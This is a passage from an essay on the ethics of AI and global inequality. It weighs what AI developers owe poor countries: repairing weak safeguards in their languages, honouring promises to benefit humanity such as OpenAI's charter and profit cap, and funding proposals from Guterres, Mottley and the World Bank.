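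It also doesn't automatically give every country a say, because it asks what people *could* reasonably reject, and a developer might try to work that out by itself. The developer would probably do this badly for people whose language its staff can't read. Consulting people also matters in principle, because a rule under which developers heard complaints only from governments that could punish them would make other governments' weakness a reason to ignore their people. Those people could object to this much as the villagers could object to a rule that let towns pollute only powerless people's rivers. And if Darwall is right that people can hold others answerable without being able to punish them, the fraud victims can at least demand an explanation.

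Leaders of poorer and smaller countries have asked for more than that. At the UN Security Council in September, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a lab to pay if its AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank. She also wants her government to have the right to switch off any system it buys, as a condition of the purchase. A contractualist could easily support both demands, because they concern Barbados's own banks and purchases and would not let Barbados decide what anyone else may use. The off-switch would not stop criminals from using the model abroad to commit fraud.

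The claim to a share of the profits is weaker. Scanlon thinks people must prevent something very bad when doing so requires only a slight sacrifice. This principle could oblige the developer to let the clinics use its model. Lister would add a duty to help build fair global institutions, but no duty to share fairly before they exist. A country whose writings helped train the model could make a stronger claim, because it would be asking for a return on its contribution.

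A state can get some of the benefits of AI without having a claim on any developer. The UN's scientific panel says that countries can adapt open-weight models using rented computers and local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A poor country could do this even if every developer ignored it, as long as somebody kept releasing good models. But criminals can download the same models, so adapting them increases the country's share of the benefits without reducing its share of the harm.

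### Promises to benefit humanity

A promise can bind the person who makes it even if the recipient has no leverage. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic says that it develops AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If these are promises to everyone, the people of the poor country have a claim on the developers that Gauthier's bargain does not give them.

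It is not clear that OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity is owed to these states. A promise to benefit one person may be owed to another, like the miner's promise to his mother to vote for the pond. If OpenAI made its promise to donors, employees and regulators, then it has a duty to them to benefit humanity. But it published the charter for anyone to read, and the trust of strangers was useful to it.

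These promises are also vague. A company could say that it benefits humanity simply by selling a useful product. It would have more trouble explaining how humanity benefits when it leaves a whole country exposed to fraud for the sake of $1 million a year. The promises therefore give the country a better case for the repair than for a share of the profits.

OpenAI made a more precise commitment to share in 2019, when it limited what investors could earn. Drago and Laine explain that the limit was meant to ensure that the company would distribute profits above a certain amount to the world if AI came to dominate the economy. OpenAI was already planning to remove the limit when they wrote in April 2025. It did so that October, and instead gave its non-profit foundation about a quarter of the company. OpenAI was free to make this change if the limit was only a policy, but if it was a promise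 to the world, only the world could release OpenAI from it, and nobody asked the people of poor countries. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before the change went ahead, but poor countries had no comparable way to intervene.

A strict contractarian would say that an AI company's promise to a poor country binds the company only as far as breaking it would hurt the company. The promise could still constrain a company that recruits idealistic researchers, because they might leave if it broke its word. The country would then have some protection, but it would depend on how much the researchers cared about people they had never met.

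Governments have been more careful about what they promise. The Delhi statement says that AI's potential is best realised only when its benefits are "shared by humanity". But Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that the signatories only took note of a charter for spreading access to AI, which they described as "voluntary and non-binding". That wording makes it very hard to accuse them of breaking a promise.

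### Proposals to share the benefits

The most concrete recent proposal is a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Guterres asked for $3 billion at the Delhi summit in February 2026, about 50 cents per person in those countries. He gave a moral reason, that AI "must belong to everyone", and a strategic one, that the fund is a small price for spreading AI in a way that benefits everyone, "including the businesses building AI" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*).

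In July, the president of the General Assembly said that the UN would not set up the fund before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Guterres was still proposing the fund in November, with more emphasis on fairness. He said the world cannot let AI "replicate — and deepen — global inequalities" (Radio Generation, *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). The Barbados summit's closing declaration named no donors.

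The World Bank avoids the question of who should pay by focusing on what developing countries can do for themselves. Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank* summarises its advice to adapt existing systems instead of building new ones, and to use several suppliers so that none becomes indispensable. This is sensible for a country with no leverage because it doesn't require anyone else's goodwill, but the Bank also warns that such countries may come to depend on technologies they don't control.

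Others appeal mainly to the interests of the powerful. Leicht argues that the United States needs stable partners in its competition with China and should help its allies understand how much AI will matter to them. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which would like to sell AI in poorer countries, told the Barbados summit that the technology needs to spread faster there.

Strategic reasons like these favour some kinds of help over others. A developer that pays for training or offers cheap access may gain future customers, and a government that does so may keep an ally away from China. Repairing a model's safeguards in a language with 3,500 users brings in almost nothing. Compensating a Barbadian bank for a hack, as Mottley wants, would cost a lab money and might encourage other victims to seek compensation.
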